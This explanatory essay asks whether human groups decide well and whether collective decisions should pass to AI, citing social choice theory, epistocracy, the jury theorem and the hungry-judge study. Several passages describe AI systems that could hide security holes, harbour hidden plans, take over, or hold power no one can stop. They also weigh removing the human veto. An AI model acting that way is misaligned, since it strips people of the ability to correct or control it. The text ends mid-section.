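# Whether humans make good collective decisions, and what that means for delegating control to AI

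## What the question asks

Every group of people must settle some matters once for everybody, such as who governs, what the tax rate is and where a new road goes. Philosophers, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how well people do this, and some propose handing part or most of the work to AI systems. In the most far-reaching proposal, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, AI systems capable of moral reflection would make the hardest choices during a period of explosive AI progress.

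The idea that the most knowledgeable should rule goes back at least to Plato. He wanted philosophers to rule because he thought that most people lack the talent for difficult political questions, and that politicians who need their support will become experts in manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* classes his proposal as a version of epistocracy, the philosopher David Estlund's term for rule by experts, or more exactly by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* extends the term to rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, alone or together. No such regime exists, but AI is entering democratic government one function at a time, largely without citizens' notice or consent, according to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Whether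 that is desirable depends on what counts as a good decision and how much of the decision the AI makes.

### Collective decisions

A collective decision is a choice that a group makes, or that someone makes for it, through some procedure. Voters in a referendum decide whether their city will build a tram. A central bank's committee sets an interest rate. A medicines agency licenses a drug for a whole country. Thousands of separate purchases and sales set the price of wheat, which guides how much land farmers plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a narrower definition, covering only decisions made for a group and meant to bind all its members. That definition excludes the wheat market, since nobody issues the price as a ruling. The wider definition suits this question better, because a market is often the alternative to a vote or an agency.

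Social choice theory, the formal study of such procedures, separates the members' inputs from the rule that combines them into one result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* represents each of *n* people's votes as 1 for one option or −1 for the other. Majority rule adds up the votes and picks the first option if the sum is above zero and the second if it is below. Dictatorship is also a rule, under which one fixed person's vote is the result, however the others vote. A group may decide badly because its members know too little or because its rule wastes what they know. If the rule is at fault, the group can change it without handing the decision to AI.

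### Three yardsticks

A good decision can mean an accurate one, one with better results than the available alternatives, or one that is faithful to people's values and comes from a fair procedure. These can differ widely. Suppose a riverside town has £60 million to spend on flood defences.

Some of the council's questions have right answers, regardless of who gives them or how the council votes. If the river has a 1 per cent chance of topping the present wall in any year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one flood in thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. A councillor who takes "hundred-year flood" to mean that the town is safe for a century is wrong.

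On the engineers' best estimates, a high wall would use up the £60 million and prevent £90 million of damage, while a lower wall, with fields upstream that can hold floodwater, would cost the same and prevent £120 million. A council that builds the high wall therefore does better than one that builds nothing, but worse than it could have done. The estimates that matter are those the council had when it chose, even if the next ten years are dry. A £300 million tidal barrier would prevent more damage than either scheme, but the comparison excludes it because the town cannot afford it.

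The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that his colleagues kept comparing existing institutions with ideal ones. He called this the nirvana approach, and the opening passage of the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) lists three fallacies that it encourages: that the grass is always greener, that there is a free lunch, and that "the people could be different". Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) notes that every real arrangement will have some flaw. Finding one therefore settles little. In the argument over AI, blunders by a town council or by an AI system don't make the case for the other until someone compares the council with a system that the town could actually obtain and supervise, counting the blunders of both.

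Suppose, finally, that the lower wall has the better figure because it protects a row of warehouses, while 300 cheap houses across the river would still flood. Whether to protect the most property or the most homes depends on what the residents care about, and measuring the river can't settle it. A well-meaning official might guess their values correctly, but a fair procedure would give them a say, which many people value for its own sake.

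Majority rule can be defended as fair or as accurate. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that accepts every possible pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the same direction when people change their votes. His proof doesn't depend on the voters being right. The case for accuracy rests on the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French thinker. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows.

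The town's decision can therefore be good by one standard and bad by another. If the chief engineer works out the risk correctly and signs the contract for the lower wall without asking anyone, the decision is accurate and has the best results available, but the people in the 300 houses had no say. The whole town could instead vote after a fair campaign and postpone the work because most voters expect a century of safety. That procedure is fair, but the voters have misjudged the risk. A council that greatly overestimates the risk may even choose the lower wall and get a good result from its mistaken estimate.

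Residents' individual rankings may also fail to produce a consistent group ranking. Suppose the town could also buy out the houses and let the land flood. One third of the residents rank the high wall first, the lower wall second and the buyout last. Another third rank the lower wall first, then the buyout, then the high wall. The rest rank the buyout first, then the high wall, then the lower wall. Two thirds prefer the high wall to the lower wall, two thirds prefer the lower wall to the buyout, and two thirds prefer the buyout to the high wall. Whatever the council picks, a two-thirds majority would prefer something else. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785, and better information does not remove it. An AI system that knew every resident's ranking would face the same cycle, and would have to break it using a rule that can't be derived from the rankings.

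### Degrees of delegation

The mildest form of delegation is advice. A system estimates the flood risk and ranks the schemes, and the council argues and votes. The council delegates more if it lets the system make some decisions itself, while people still set the limits and correct the errors. For example, the system might award grants for household flood barriers under published criteria, with a right of appeal to an official who can overturn a refusal.

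Beyond that point, people can lose control in two ways, both named in Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026). Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of future AI development, uses "decision handoff" for letting AI systems make decisions in practice, even if a person still signs off on them. He compares this to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, and he could overrule the vizier tomorrow, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or ban a new religion should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. The town has made a decision handoff when the council still votes on the flood budget every spring but always passes the system's draft.

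Trust handoff means putting AI systems in a position to do grave harm if they chose to. For example, the town's system might run the sluice gates and also guard the network that controls them, so that nobody could stop it from flooding the streets. This could happen even if the council still wrote every budget itself.

Programmers already hand off both trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. They hand off some trust when they let an AI system write most of a program, knowing that it could hide a security hole in the code. If they also accept each of its suggestions with a keystroke unless it looks insane within two seconds, they are handing off some decisions. Kokotajlo reserves the unqualified terms for the largest cases, in which AI systems could plausibly take over the world, or in practice steer the course of society. He expects people to hand off trust before decisions. He can conceive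 of AI systems making all the important decisions under safeguards so good that a revolt would fail, but he finds this hard to imagine in practice.

The two handoffs require different assurances. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a charity's search for a chief executive. The board may be certain that a candidate will never lie to it or resist dismissal, but still reject her because she would take risks it dislikes or lead the charity in a direction it does not want. Alignment, meaning how closely an AI system's aims match those of the people it acts for, therefore matters even for a system that obeys every order.

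Readers of the post found the terms imprecise. One pointed out that a company's employees could ruin it if they all set out to, yet it would be odd to say that the owners have "handed off trust" to them. This reader would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether power sits with one AI system or with several competing ones. Kokotajlo himself treats both handoffs as matters of degree, so the disagreement is largely about whether a single word should mark a point on the scale. Another reader raised a more serious problem, which concerns the end of the scale that looks safe. A president may make all his own decisions but base them on briefings that an AI system wrote, which the reader suggested calling an "epistemic handoff". Taking advice from an AI system is the mildest degree of handoff only if the person has some other way to find things out.

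The degree of delegation can also differ from task to task. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses AI systems that would do virtually all the work of building their successors and managing the risks of advanced AI, including strategy. The aim is still for people to keep the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

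### The argument in four premises

In outline, the case for delegation runs as follows:

1. People decide badly together.
2. AI decides better.
3. The better decider should decide.
4. People can transfer control safely.

Therefore people should hand collective decisions to AI.

The question descends from an argument against democracy. Estlund's *Making truth safe for democracy* breaks that argument into three tenets: political claims about what ought to be done are often true or false; a relatively small number of people know the truth about them significantly better than others; and this knowledge is a strong moral reason for those people to hold power. Rejecting any one tenet is enough to avoid the conclusion. Socrates, as Estlund reads him, agreed that the wise have a special claim to rule but denied that anyone was wise enough. In the modern version of the argument, the wise ruler is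 an AI.

It also needs a premise about safe transfer, which Estlund's list lacks. He considers rulers who know what is right and fail to do it, but he thinks institutions, circumstances and good character can often restrain temptation. That is a much larger assumption with AI. If the system wrongly refuses a grant, a household loses some weeks, and the council can switch the system off. But after a full trust handoff, nobody can count on an institution to contain the system if its aims turn out to be bad.

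Human failure matters less to the argument than its place at the top suggests. If AI decides better, the better decider should decide, and the transfer is safe, then the conclusion follows even if people decide rather well. But the worse people decide, the more there is to gain from a transfer, and the more risk it might be worth. Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, gives incompetence a larger role. Estlund had objected that expertise does not give anyone authority over others. A nutritionist may know which diet would be good for someone, but has no right to impose it. Brennan replies in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* that his argument does not give experts a right to rule. It rests on the "anti-authority tenet" that incompetent people have no claim to power over others.

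People who think large groups decide well reject the premise that humans make bad collective decisions. Their view also makes it harder to show that AI decides better, because a system that outperforms the average voter may still do worse than a million voters together if their individual mistakes cancel out.

People who believe citizens should rule themselves can accept that someone else would decide better. They deny that the better decider should therefore decide, which is close to what Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls "the epistocratic claim". Their objection concerns legitimacy, a ruler's right to decide for others. Estlund asks who will know the knowers, since he sees no expert whom all reasonable citizens could accept as one.

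*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) challenges the same inference on the basis of results. Different procedures can produce different options to choose from. Suppose a farmer comes to the town's public meeting and offers her fields for storing floodwater, an offer the engineer would never have heard about working alone. Even if the residents choose clumsily, they may end up with a better scheme than the best one on the engineer's shorter list.

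The remaining position is that AI should advise and not decide. People who hold it mainly deny that control can be transferred safely. They can accept that people decide badly without help and that AI knows more. But if the town can have a council with good AI advice, they think AI has to decide better than that council, not just better than an unaided one. A transfer is also unsafe if it can't be reversed. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place during any handoff, in case AI systems later hand the decisions back. One reader answered that this may not be enough, because an institution can formally continue to exist while the people in it lose the skill to take back control.

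## The case for handing decisions to AI

Most people who want governments to rely more on AI would start with tax returns, benefit claims and permits, where officials apply the same rules to thousands of cases a year. Others want AI to advise ministers or monitor them, and a few would let it make nearly every important decision.

### Software compared with officials

Critics of machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in large sets of data, say it is too complex, opaque and prone to bias for government work. The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) reply in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that officials already have all of these faults. An algorithm is a series of steps for reaching a result, so courts and legislatures use algorithms too, and so does an official's brain, which nobody can inspect to find out why she refused a claim. Agencies should therefore ask whether people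 or software would do a given task better, rather than whether the software is perfect. Demsetz likewise warned against comparing real institutions with ideal ones.

Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, suggests that the more than one thousand human adjudicators who decide disability claims for the United States Social Security Administration have for decades made arbitrary awards and favoured white applicants over black ones. In 2011 independent researchers compared the fifteen busiest judges in one Dallas office. The strictest granted fewer than 10 per cent of claims and the most generous over 90 per cent. The agency disputed parts of the study, but if the judges had similar cases, an applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge decided the claim.

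Software would at least treat identical cases the same way. This consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a program that rejected every case would also be consistent. Software can also weigh far more facts at once than a person, whose working memory holds about four variables, and it works faster. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, Coglianese and Lai cite the US tax authority, which in early 2022 had a backlog of up to 35 million returns and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to clear it.

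They say an agency should hand over a decision only if it can state the goal precisely and has relevant, up-to-date data. It must then check that the software improves on the existing process, and plan for accountability and public participation. In the riverside town, grants for household flood barriers could meet these conditions, because the criteria are public and the council can later see which houses flooded. The choice between protecting warehouses and protecting homes could not, because the residents disagree about the goal. Coglianese thinks machine learning, combined with simulations, might one day pick the best of several rules that people had drafted, though people would still have to define "best".

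Their evidence on groups is weaker. They list the Bay of Pigs invasion, the Challenger disaster, poor responses to COVID-19 and the rushed American exit from Afghanistan, and they cite one researcher's estimate that about half of all organisational decisions fail. The list can't show how often groups fail, because it leaves out the decisions that went well. The estimate does give a failure rate, but nobody knows how often software would have failed at the same decisions. Coglianese also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule can combine people's rankings in a fully rational way. That limit applies to AI as well, as does the town's cycle of preferences.

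### From competence to a duty to consult

Brennan's competence principle would make the choice of decision-making method a matter of justice. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that it is presumptively unjust to take away citizens' lives, liberty or property, or to seriously harm their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. On the same presumption, a political decision has authority only if a competent body makes it competently and in good faith. If the existing method is incompetent, the presumption favours replacing it with a competent one. Brennan had voters in mind, but the principle does not require the replacement to be human.

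Some advocates of AI conclude from this that officials have a duty to consult it. They argue that officials owe the public the best decisions they can make with their abilities and resources, either because they promised this on taking office or because the public's welfare depends on it. Trying hard with a poor method is not enough. If a provably better method is available at reasonable cost, officials must use it unless they have an overriding reason not to. An accurate and ethical AI system could be such a method. Officials would then have to consult it on all public business and review their own opinions in light of its suggestions, though they could still reject those suggestions. Until such a system exists, they may experiment with AI but have no duty to use it.

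Brennan's principle doesn't by itself establish a duty to use the better method, because it forbids only incompetence, and a competent official may still do worse than a machine. A family doctor who treats pneumonia correctly isn't incompetent just because a specialist would have spotted it a day earlier. The duty therefore rests on the separate claim about what officials owe the public. Where officials are incompetent, the principle calls for replacing their method, which may mean more than giving them an adviser.

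It is also hard to prove that one political decision was better than another. Defenders of the duty suggest using computer simulations to rerun events with different choices and compare the results with what happened. They accept that people would still disagree about some of the outcomes. For example, closer ties with a hostile government might look like a step towards peace or a betrayal of allies. They reply that if nobody can tell whether the system chose well, nobody can tell that it did any harm either. But the duty applies only to provably better systems, so it would not apply in those cases.

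Supporters of delegation have a stronger reply to people who want someone to hold responsible when a decision goes wrong. Nobody can meaningfully punish software, but engineers can correct a system after one error and update every copy of it, whereas politicians often repeat their predecessors' mistakes. This reply works if the purpose of accountability is to prevent the next mistake. However, a bad correction would also reach every copy at once.

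### Tired judges and other evidence of bias

The duty to consult matters most if officials' unaided judgement is poor. The usual evidence that it is poor comes from biases in individuals. One often cited is ego depletion, the theory that all mental effort draws on a shared pool of energy, so effort on one task leaves less for the next. Later tests do not justify treating the theory as conclusively proven, although supporters of the duty have done so.

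Psychologists often measure an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention, 0.8 is large. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) cites a statistical review of experiments on depletion, the idea that one short task can drain a person's willpower. After correcting for journals' preference for positive results, the review put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25. When 23 laboratories repeated one depletion experiment with 2,142 participants in all, they found an effect of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. Ordinary exhaustion is different, and surgeons may still make more mistakes at the end of a long shift.

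The best-known illustration comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 decisions by eight judges over fifty days. Prisoners at the start of a session succeeded about 65 per cent of the time. The rate fell almost to zero before the next meal break and returned to about 65 per cent after it. Coglianese cites the result as evidence that fatigue affects justice. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) found the study cited throughout the literature on AI in law, where writers use it to answer worries about biased software.

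The drop is suspiciously large. Glöckner puts it at a *d* of 1.96, about eight times the top of the range for depletion. In *Impossibly hungry judges*, Lakens (2017) compares it to the difference in height between Dutch men and women, about 13 centimetres. If hunger affected people that strongly, he argues, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45.

The original analysis also depended on the cases coming up in a roughly random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed a parole judge, three lawyers and five prison and court staff, who told them the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within each session prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and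 his colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they accounted for legal representation, but Chatziathanasiou notes that they did not report how much smaller it had become.

Glöckner then showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same curve. Favourable rulings took longer, 7.37 minutes on average against 5.21 for refusals. He simulated an unbiased judge who hears cases in random order, 36 per cent of them deserving a favourable ruling, and who stops for a break when the next case looks too long for the time left. With five minutes to go, only 12 per cent of the favourable cases would fit, but 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones would. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit is therefore

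(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 per cent instead of 36. The longer case waits until after the break, which raises the success rate at the start of the next session.

This requires the judge or the staff to have some idea how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and his colleagues say that the judges knew no details of the next case. The pattern disappeared in Glöckner's simulations without such foresight, but it came back when he assumed that successive rulings were slightly correlated and dropped the last 5 per cent of each session, as the original researchers had. The judges may still have been hungry or tired, but the fall from 65 per cent to nearly zero can't be used to measure human weakness.

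Chatziathanasiou argues that the story distorts the comparison Coglianese and Lai ask for. If reformers overstate how badly judges decide, they will accept worse software than they should, and may damage trust in the courts. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, use the term "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines will decide better because humans decide badly. They consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people.

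### From one person's bias to a group's decision

Even a well-established bias in individuals does not show that groups decide badly. Suppose five of the town's councillors estimate the damage from a flood that would cost £90 million. They say £60 million, £75 million, £95 million, £105 million and £115 million. They are wrong by £18 million on average, but their average estimate is exactly £90 million. Now suppose all five have just watched footage of a disastrous flood elsewhere, and each adds £40 million. Their average rises to £130 million, and a sixth councillor who had watched the same footage would not bring it down.

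An experiment that tests people one at a time can measure how large each person's errors are, but it can't by itself show whether those errors would cancel out in a group or whether a procedure such as an appeal would catch them. The Dallas judges are an example of how much procedure matters. Each claimant's result seems to have depended on a single judge, and the agency could have reduced that dependence by sending doubtful claims to a panel, with or without software.

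Groups can also all make the same mistake. The Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into creating small schools after research on 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania found that the best ones were usually small. Wainer and Zwerling pointed out in 2006 that the worst ones also tended to be small. If pupils' results vary independently, the average result of a school with 50 pupils will vary about three times as much as that of a school with 500, so small schools are overrepresented among both the best and the worst. At least half a dozen other organisations and a US government department also favoured small schools. Involving more organisations did not correct the mistake, because they had all drawn the same conclusion from the same pattern. This is better evidence for outside analysis, by AI or by a statistician, than studies of how hunger affects judges' decisions.

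### More reliable institutions

Other advocates want to use AI to make organisations more honest. A small number of leaders make many of the most important decisions, and it is hard to say who should oversee them. Few executives or ministers would agree to round-the-clock surveillance, but an AI system could monitor them and reveal only serious misconduct. Engineers could also inspect the system far more closely than they could a person. AI could also help leaders reason and negotiate with other organisations.

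The aim is an organisation that avoids corruption or lies with, say, 99.99 per cent reliability. This is a demanding standard. If each of twenty managers independently has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a year without taking a bribe, the chance that all twenty do so is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If each has a 99.99 per cent chance, the chance that all twenty do so rises to about 99.8 per cent.

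No existing AI system has been shown to fail less than once in 10,000 opportunities. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A laboratory can run that many tests on software, but nobody can test a minister's response to bribes that many times. The result is informative only if the system behaves at work as it did in the tests.

Advocates hope regulation could set off a cycle of improvement. Governments would let AI companies build more powerful systems only if the companies met strict standards of conduct. The companies would use their existing AI to meet those standards, and regulators and auditors would adopt the resulting tools. Governments would then review the rules for the next stage.

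Critics point out that organisations already ignore easy ways to make better decisions. Any board could ask its members to put probabilities on simple forecasts and check them later, but hardly any do. The obstacle is office politics and bureaucracy, so better technology may change little until influential people have a reason to want good decisions. Coglianese reports research in which politicians were worse at judging evidence when they had more of it, because they could pick out whatever supported their existing beliefs. An AI adviser could easily give them more evidence to choose from.

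Advocates agree that many organisations would change only under outside pressure. They also suggest that well-run companies adopt methods that work, and that putting probabilities on forecasts may not be much use to senior executives. This answers the critics but somewhat weakens the case for AI, because companies that sensibly ignore a weak method are not evidence that people decide badly.

### Handing over the largest decisions

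*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics under that pen name, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He suggests that voters might elect AI representatives, or that governments might keep giving political rights to digital minds until those minds outnumbered people. AI might also take over gradually, with no set date, much as each generation takes over from its parents.

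He thinks AI could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. He argues that evolution did not design people to be good, whereas developers can give AI moral aims and make it as honest or compassionate as they like. More intelligent systems would handle problems people may never have faced, such as dividing up the resources of space. And during very rapid technological change, some threats might require a response faster than any person could give.

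The argument from speed can hold even if people decide well, since a wise government can still be too slow, but it holds only if nobody can slow events down. The argument from virtue depends more on predicting how an AI would govern. Bentham's Bulldog finds current AI models nicer and more reflective than most people, and suspects he would prefer Claude, Anthropic's model, to most presidents if it were coherent enough for the job. But good answers in a chat are weak evidence of how a system would govern.

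Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems that revise their values through moral argument, because he thinks a wrong answer to a hard ethical question could waste most of the future's potential value. One such question is how to compare populations. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level theory counts an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. If a trillion people each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 5, totalism gives this world a value of plus one trillion. The critical-level theory counts each life as 1 − 5 = −4, for a total of minus four trillion. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts people would act on the answer if they had it.

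He would not hand over most critical decisions to any present system. Six conditions would have to hold beforehand:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the AI has no hidden plans of its own, either from its conduct when it could misbehave or from direct study of its internal workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** it cares about finding moral truths, sometimes reaches views that people don't hold, and changes its mind for good reasons.
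- **No lock-in:** it does not try to make its present values permanent.
- **Coherence:** its preferences are stable over time, which he says is not true of current models.
- **Intelligence:** it is able enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more able than people before it takes over most of them.
- **Testing:** it has made good decisions where less was at stake, for example in running a company, and has then advised people on important decisions for some time.

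He treats alignment failures and the danger that someone might seize power through the AI as reasons to hand over control carefully. Philosophical aptitude may be the hardest condition to check. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about the questions he wants the AI to settle. An AI's success at running a company would not settle those questions either. He accepts that ethical answers are harder to verify than answers in many other fields, but he thinks the problem is difficult, not hopeless.

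### The argument from past moral error

His main reason for distrusting human control is historical. He quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who doubts that any society before ours avoided systematic oppression, unnecessary wars and the torture of prisoners. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it would be suspicious if ours were the first to escape serious moral error. He suspects that people are wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and that they may later mistreat digital minds in enormous numbers. More powerful technology would make such errors larger, and some might become permanent. An AI system that made decisions on explicitly moral grounds would be less likely to make them. To the complaint that letting AI decide would disenfranchise people, part of his reply is that human rule might exclude digital minds.

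Critics can reply that people also corrected many of those errors. Legislatures abolished slavery and extended the vote to women after long campaigns, often led in part by the people who suffered under the old rules. This history suggests that our society is making grave mistakes and that it can find some of them. Bentham's Bulldog grants that human decision-making "has improved dramatically over time", but sees no guarantee that it will improve quickly enough. He adds that the remaining errors may be the hardest to correct, because people tend to make the changes they mind least. The two sides therefore disagree about how much time there is and whether people will still be able to undo their mistakes later.

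The argument also gives a reason to doubt the AI, because if our society has serious moral blind spots, so do the people who will build the system, choose its training and judge its philosophy. An AI system built in 1750 to the satisfaction of slaveholders might have skillfully defended slavery. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that open-ended reflection would free an AI system from its makers' errors. It might, but the history of human error can't show that it would.

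He applies the same history to the suggestion that people should keep control and take advice from AI. He thinks past societies with AI advisers would have avoided some of their worst errors but ignored the advice on others. He argues that once AI makes much better decisions than people, a human veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, and the beginner can check Carlsen's record. A government would need comparable evidence about an AI system's moral judgement before giving up the veto.

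## The case that many people together decide well

Epistemic democrats ("epistemic" means concerned with knowledge) argue that democracies tend to reach correct decisions as well as fair ones. Their argument does not require the average voter to be wise. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a group's success depends more on cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how its members think, than on each member's ability. She concludes that open discussion followed by a majority vote can beat any form of rule by the few. Goodin and Spiekermann's *An epistemic theory of democracy* relies more on the mathematics of voting. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *The epistemology of democracy* (2006) puts more weight on a democracy's ability to learn from its mistakes.

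These arguments apply only if there is a correct answer that the vote itself doesn't create. The riverside town can be right or wrong about which flood scheme prevents more damage, but philosophers dispute whether it can be right or wrong about protecting homes before warehouses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the mathematics does not require universal moral truths. Values that a society shared before the vote would be enough.

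### The jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem covers a choice between two options, one of them correct. Suppose each of *n* voters, with *n* odd, is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Take three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. The share of correct votes settles near 60 per cent as the group grows, and bad luck rarely drags it below half.

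The same arithmetic means that larger groups do worse when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2 per cent. But 40 per cent can be enough when there are more than two options. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that in a very large group, the correct option is almost certain to get the most votes if each voter is more likely to pick it than any particular wrong one. This holds, for example, if each voter has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the best of three schemes and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of the others.

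A large group can also make up for its members' lack of skill. Three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time will be right about 90 per cent of the time by majority vote. With 101 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 84 per cent of the time, but with 1,001 such voters it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. But adding a few weak members to a small committee can make it worse. If an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time is joined by two colleagues who guess by tossing a coin, the majority is right only 65 per cent of the time. A town that wanted only its best judges to vote would have to identify them, and an obvious proxy such as a university degree might mislead it.

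Democratic Audit's *Book Review* (2020) lists sincerity, alongside competence and independence, among the conditions in Goodin and Spiekermann's argument. Even people who all want the right answer may have a reason to vote against their own opinion. Suppose one of nine jurors thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, so she should be less sure of guilt. If all nine reason this way, they may acquit someone they all think is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reasoning undermines itself, because it assumes that the other jurors vote sincerely. In a large electorate, where one vote rarely decides the result, a slight preference for honesty is enough to make sincere voting sensible.

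### Voters who share a source

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops residents from copying each other's votes, but they may all have read the same leaflet. Suppose that in half of all decisions the 101 voters follow one source, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79,

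or 79 per cent instead of 98. A million voters would do hardly any better, because half of their decisions would still be only as good as the leaflet.

The damage is greater if each voter separately copies an opinion leader half the time. When the leader is right, each other voter has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of being right, and the majority is almost certainly right. When the leader is wrong, that chance falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the majority is almost certainly wrong. The majority is therefore right about 60 per cent of the time, no more often than the leader alone. A large crowd does better only if each voter copies less than one time in six. The same calculation would apply to a panel of AI systems that make correlated errors.

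Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann address this problem in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*. If an analyst holds the voters' shared evidence fixed, the remaining differences between voters can plausibly be independent. But some evidence is misleading, and voters who rely on it will be wrong more often than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that voters do well more often than they do badly. For example, cases in which each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right must be at least as common as cases in which each has a 40 per cent chance.

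Suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time when the evidence is good, which it is in four decisions out of five, and 40 per cent of the time when it is misleading, as it is in the fifth. Overall, a single voter is right 56 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 65 per cent and a majority of 101 about 79 per cent. Larger groups do better than smaller ones, but no group can exceed 80 per cent, because a large group is almost certain to be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

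In this version of the theorem, education and public discussion matter more. Discussion makes people's evidence more alike, which reduces their independence somewhat, but it also gives each person more information. If discussion raised the accuracy of each of 11 residents from 40 to 60 per cent, the accuracy of their majority would rise from 25 to 75 per cent. Discussion can also spread a false rumour or promote a bad opinion leader, and only experiments on social influence can show how often that happens.

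### Averaging guesses

Groups often need a number, such as the likely cost of a flood, rather than a yes or no. The diversity prediction theorem, which Page made well known, relates the error of the group's average to the errors of its members. Call the truth *t*, each guess *x* and the average guess *m*. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*).

Squaring both sides gives

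(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)².

Now average over everyone. The middle term disappears, because guesses above the average exactly balance guesses below it. Rearranging what is left gives

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)².

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose three people guess 80, 90 and 130 when the truth is 110. Their average guess is 100, so its squared error is 100. Their individual squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 566.7. The squared distances of their guesses from 100 are 400, 100 and 900, so the variance is 466.7, and 566.7 − 466.7 = 100.

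Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the members' average squared error. The average guess can still be worse than the best member's guess. If the truth had been 90, the second person would have been exactly right and the group's average would have been 10 too high.

The formula does not make disagreement valuable in itself. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that ability and diversity play unequal parts in the formula. If the person who guessed 80 says 50 instead, the variance more than doubles, to 1,066.7, but the average individual squared error rises to 1,466.7. The group's guess is now 90, which is 20 away from the truth instead of 10. Diversity also does not protect a group from a shared bias. After the five councillors watched the flood footage, their guesses were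 as spread out as before, but all were now too high.

### Diversity against ability

The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in 2004 that a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones. *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) points out that Landemore's case rests heavily on their work. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) reports that writers typically treat Hong and Page's claim as support for democracy over epistocracy.

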